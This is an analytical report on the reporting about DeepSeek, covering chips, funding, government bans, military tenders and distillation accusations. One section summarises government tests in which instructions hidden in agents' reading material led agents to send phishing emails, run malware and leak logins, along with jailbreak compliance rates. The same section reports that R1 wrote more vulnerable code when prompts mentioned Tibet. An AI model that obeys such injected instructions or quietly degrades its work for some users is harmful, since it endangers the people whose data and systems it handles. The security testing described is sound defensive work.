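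Later evidence for the Huawei partnership is stronger than anything available in April. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek now serves substantial traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950. On December 1 the company disclosed figures for a two-hour period in which the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Most of the input was cached, which explains much of the quick start. DeepSeek also published the code it uses, so outside engineers can test its performance on the same hardware.

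Training on Huawei's chips is still mostly a plan. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek will use them for its next generation of models. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the intended core hardware. After R2, these reports are better read as evidence of DeepSeek's intentions than as a release date.

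### A chip of its own

DeepSeek may eventually want to depend less on Huawei as well. In July 2026, three people told Reuters that the company was developing its own chip for inference. One of them said the project had begun about a year earlier and that DeepSeek was still in talks with chip designers, manufacturers and memory suppliers. Two said the company was recruiting chip engineers without advertising the jobs.

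An inference chip is easier to develop than a training chip, and it can be cheaper and use less power than a general-purpose processor. But Reuters' story at DZRH News listed serious obstacles. Competitive designs usually take years, and American rules keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign factories and restrict China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory such chips need. The story establishes that DeepSeek was exploring a chip, but not whether it will ever make one.

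### Was funding never the problem?

The February 2025 exclusive ended with a remark from Liang's 2024 interview: "Our problem has never been funding." He said the problem was the embargo on high-end chips. In the full interview, he first said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term", a qualification that Reuters left out.

By April 2026 DeepSeek was seeking outside investors at a reported valuation of more than $20 billion. It closed its first round in June, raising about $7 billion at a valuation that Reuters had put at $52 billion to $59 billion. Pires (2026), in *DeepSeek suspende nova ronda de financiamento*, gives a slightly lower range and names Tencent, CATL and a state AI fund among the investors. As that round was closing, DeepSeek announced it would double the size of every department, according to a Bloomberg story in Perfil (2026).

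In July, DeepSeek told some prospective investors that its second funding round was on hold. Posts had spread online about remarks Liang had reportedly made to investors during the first round, concerning China's dependence on Nvidia and its lag behind the United States, and he was unhappy about the publicity. TechNews' *中美 AI 差距在「算力」非人才！梁文鋒直言引熱議，DeepSeek 新輪融資喊卡* (2026) summarised him as saying that the gap lay in computing power, not talent. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) cautions that Bloomberg, which broke the news of the pause, had not confirmed that the posts were authentic.

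The pause was short, and by October DeepSeek had reportedly raised 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says this was nearly double the initial target and that a stock-market listing could follow early in 2027. The minimum reported in July was only 10 billion yuan, so either DeepSeek raised its target or the earlier figure was just a lower limit.

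The two rounds together raised about 150 billion yuan, some 125 times what High-Flyer had spent on its two clusters. A company doesn't usually raise that much if its owner can pay for everything it wants to do, so Liang's remark about money no longer describes DeepSeek, even if it was true in 2024. But if the leaked remarks are genuine, he was still complaining about chips two years later, telling investors that a lack of computing power was holding China back.

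## What did the reports say about security fears, bans and military use?

Baptista's stories mention government restrictions on DeepSeek only in passing. Reuters' R2 exclusive, for example, has one sentence about governments "from South Korea to Italy" removing the app from national app stores on privacy grounds. Colleagues did the main reporting on restrictions, including Karen Freifeld and Alexandra Alper, who reported in March 2025 that US Commerce Department bureaus had barred DeepSeek from government devices. Baptista's main contribution on security is the October 2025 investigation with Fanny Potkin into how the Chinese military uses the company's models.

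### Which governments restricted DeepSeek, and why

Most restrictions outside the United States date from the weeks after R1's release. Fortune (2025) reported the earliest, and Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) lists later developments country by country.

| Place | Measure | Main stated ground | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
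| Italy | Nationwide block, January 2025 | Data protection | No reported change |
| Australia | Ban on federal government systems, February 2025 | National security | No reported change |
| Taiwan | Ban in government departments, February 2025 | Security | No reported change |
| South Korea | Blocks on government devices and a halt to new app downloads, February 2025 | Data protection | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
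| US states, including Texas, New York and Virginia | Bans on government devices, early 2025 | Data security | No reported change |
| US federal civilian agencies | Order to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove existing ones, July 2026 | Chinese access to data; software flaws | In force |

On January 28, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. This was a weak defence, because EU data-protection law covers any company that offers services to people in the EU. On January 30, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Fortune dates the block to January 28, the day the Garante sent its questions.

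Australia's ban is narrower. Radio Free Asia's *China calls Australia’s DeepSeek ban ‘politicization of technological issues’* (2025) notes that the ban exempts corporate bodies such as Australia Post, and it doesn't apply to private users either. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the intelligence service had found an unacceptable risk, but the government didn't publish the assessment.

South Korea's privacy regulator published the most useful evidence. It halted new downloads in mid-February, after DeepSeek acknowledged neglecting some of the country's rules on personal data. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The text of users' prompts had gone to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had wanted to improve its service and had stopped sending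 the prompts. The finding shows that the privacy concerns had a factual basis, although Volcano Engine is a business and not part of the Chinese state.

In the United States, individual agencies acted first. NASA and the Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, and 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate. A December 2025 law then dealt with the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

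The Department of Homeland Security extended the restrictions to civilian agencies in an order dated July 24, 2026, which became public in October. The order, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), covers DeepSeek's own products and third-party products built on its models. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. If the period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, about four weeks before the public learned of the order. Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

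Beijing has answered most of these measures in similar terms. After the American order, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of overstretching national security and politicising technology and trade, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm China's interests, Zhang reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

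In February 2025 the foreign ministry had also said that China would never require companies or individuals "to illegally collect or store data". That doesn't answer the main objection, which is that Chinese law lets the authorities demand data, so a request can be legal in China and still be unacceptable to a foreign government.

### Why the app and a downloaded model carry different risks

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company's servers, where the model produces an answer. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* quotes the company's privacy policy, under which the information DeepSeek collects is stored in China. The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* reports that the company also records "key stroke patterns or rhythms". Youm Heung-youl, a professor of data security at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea, said Chinese companies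 must comply with government requests for data, which American companies typically resist.

A downloaded model doesn't need DeepSeek's servers. It can run on the user's own machines, so prompts and answers can stay there. If an American cloud company runs the model for its customers, that company receives their data instead of DeepSeek. The most common reason for the bans therefore applies to DeepSeek's app, website and paid service, but not to a private copy of the model.

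A private copy can still have faults that come from training. Homeland Security warned that the models "may contain malware", but the weights themselves are unlikely to contain ordinary malware, because DeepSeek publishes them in a file format designed to hold numbers, not executable code. Bad behavior in particular circumstances is harder to rule out, because nobody can reliably detect it by inspecting the numbers.

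The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary tests. The rate rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of training than sabotage.

The main official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. To test agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email, it hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read and checked whether they obeyed. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey than those using leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails,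 ran malware and passed on users' login details.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Jailbreaking is mostly a risk to the people a malicious user could harm with the model's help. The hijacking result matters more to a government agency, because its own data would be at risk even if it ran the model on its own computers.

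The Commerce Department has an interest in promoting American AI, so CAISI's conclusions warrant some caution. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. A bigger limitation is that the tests predate V4. For products that run DeepSeek's models on American servers, security weaknesses of this kind are the main justification for the federal ban, so tests of the current models would be more relevant than the privacy policy.

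### The investigation into military use

In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms manufacturer, unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early example of what AI could do for the armed forces. Baptista and Potkin began their October story with the P60, then drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records to see how far such work extended.

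The best evidence of demand for DeepSeek was in tenders, which are notices inviting suppliers to bid. In 2025, Reuters saw a dozen from entities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that indicated use of DeepSeek models, and only one that referred to Qwen, the rival model from Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed several hundred PLA tenders over six months and found that DeepSeek-related ones were becoming more frequent. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders.

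Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to respond to "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional team of planners 48 hours.

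Reuters could not verify the 48-second claim, and the comparison with a human team is doubtful. To finish in 48 hours, the team would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds without a break, which is too fast for any planning staff to give each one serious attention. It is also unclear how much of the work DeepSeek did, since ordinary simulation software can run thousands of variations quickly without a language model.

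Some of the story's most striking examples may not involve DeepSeek. The PLA's tender for robot dogs that scout in packs and clear explosives dates from November 2024, a month before V3 came out, and Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone fulfilled it. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help, but the story doesn't link all of them to DeepSeek. The headline presents robot dogs and drone swarms as ways China "could use DeepSeek", which implies a closer connection than the documents support.

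Baptista and Potkin's article, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran in full as Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, also covered the chips cited in patent applications. Over two years, academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at the "Seven Sons", a group of universities under US sanctions, filed 35 applications that referred to Nvidia's A100. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend hardware. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in images taken from a distance, and stated that it had trained the model on A100s.

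Those patents are good evidence that military researchers had access to A100s, but they don't show that anyone broke the law to get them. Chinese institutions could buy the chip freely until the 2022 ban, and Reuters could not determine whether these chips were acquired before then. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that recycling small quantities of old products "doesn't enable anything new", and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications. But Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the defence university, had told Reuters the year before that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

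Hardly anyone else answered Reuters' questions in detail. Huawei and the Pentagon declined to comment. China's defence ministry, DeepSeek, Norinco, Alibaba, the robot maker Unitree and the universities and companies behind the patents and papers did not respond, nor did the US Treasury and Commerce departments.

### What tenders and patents can prove

A tender reliably shows what a military unit wanted to buy on a given date, but not that a supplier delivered the product or that it worked. A contract award would be evidence of a purchase, and an acceptance report or footage from an exercise would be better evidence of use. A patent application shows that the applicants worked on an idea and wanted legal rights over it, but they don't have to build anything. Baptista and Potkin reported that Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, and warned that patents don't necessarily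 indicate operational technology.

The documents also don't prove that DeepSeek cooperated, because anyone, including an army, can download its models without telling the company. Reuters had reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool on Llama, Meta's open model, but their use of it did not make Meta a supplier to the Chinese armed forces.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry, and accused the company of sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. DeepSeek did not respond. Paige McNamee summarised the story at Capital Brief. In October, a department spokesperson also told Baptista and Potkin that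 DeepSeek had willingly provided such support.

The procurement records support the claim that the military wanted DeepSeek's models. They are much weaker support for the claim that DeepSeek helped "willingly", which would require evidence of contracts, staff or technical help from the company. The US government has not published any such evidence, though it may have intelligence that it can't release.

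### Did DeepSeek use barred chips?

In June 2025, the same official accused DeepSeek of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the chip controls. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, in a cluster in mainland China. That would appear to violate the export controls. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips and say publicly that it had used Huawei's.

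The official was anonymous, and Reuters reported no documents or technical data to support the accusation. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. When V4 came out two months later, Huawei said publicly that its chips had been used for some of the training. The rest could have used Blackwells, which would fit the accusation, or older Nvidia chips that DeepSeek held legally. Invoices, shipping records or an account from someone who worked on the cluster could settle the question, but none has become public.

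### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. AI companies often do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models.

Both companies accused DeepSeek of this in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek.

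The US government then took up the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned of campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* described a State Department cable that named DeepSeek.

The most detailed official account is a joint advisory on distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, partly through intermediaries that disguised where the requests came from. They wrote that DeepSeek had used this material to train V3 and R1, and listed twelve American models it had copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025.

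That list can't be right. At least eight of the twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later updates, such as R1-0528 or V3.1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so the dates would still be wrong. The section on DeepSeek also gives no account records or traffic data that an outsider could check. These problems make the advisory poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original V3 and R1, but they don't disprove the accusation, and OpenAI and Anthropic can see their own logs.

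The agencies also called the $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Buying such data would hardly change the figure, since a billion output tokens from o1 would cost $60,000 at the list price of $60 per million. The stronger argument is that good answers from another company's model can save a developer much more in research than they cost to buy.

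Beijing has dismissed the accusations. DeepSeek partly answered them in the September 2025 Nature paper, which Baptista covered in the story on R1's training cost. The company said V3 had learned from web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly, but that this was not deliberate. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method was probably good enough without them because other labs had since achieved strong results with similar methods.
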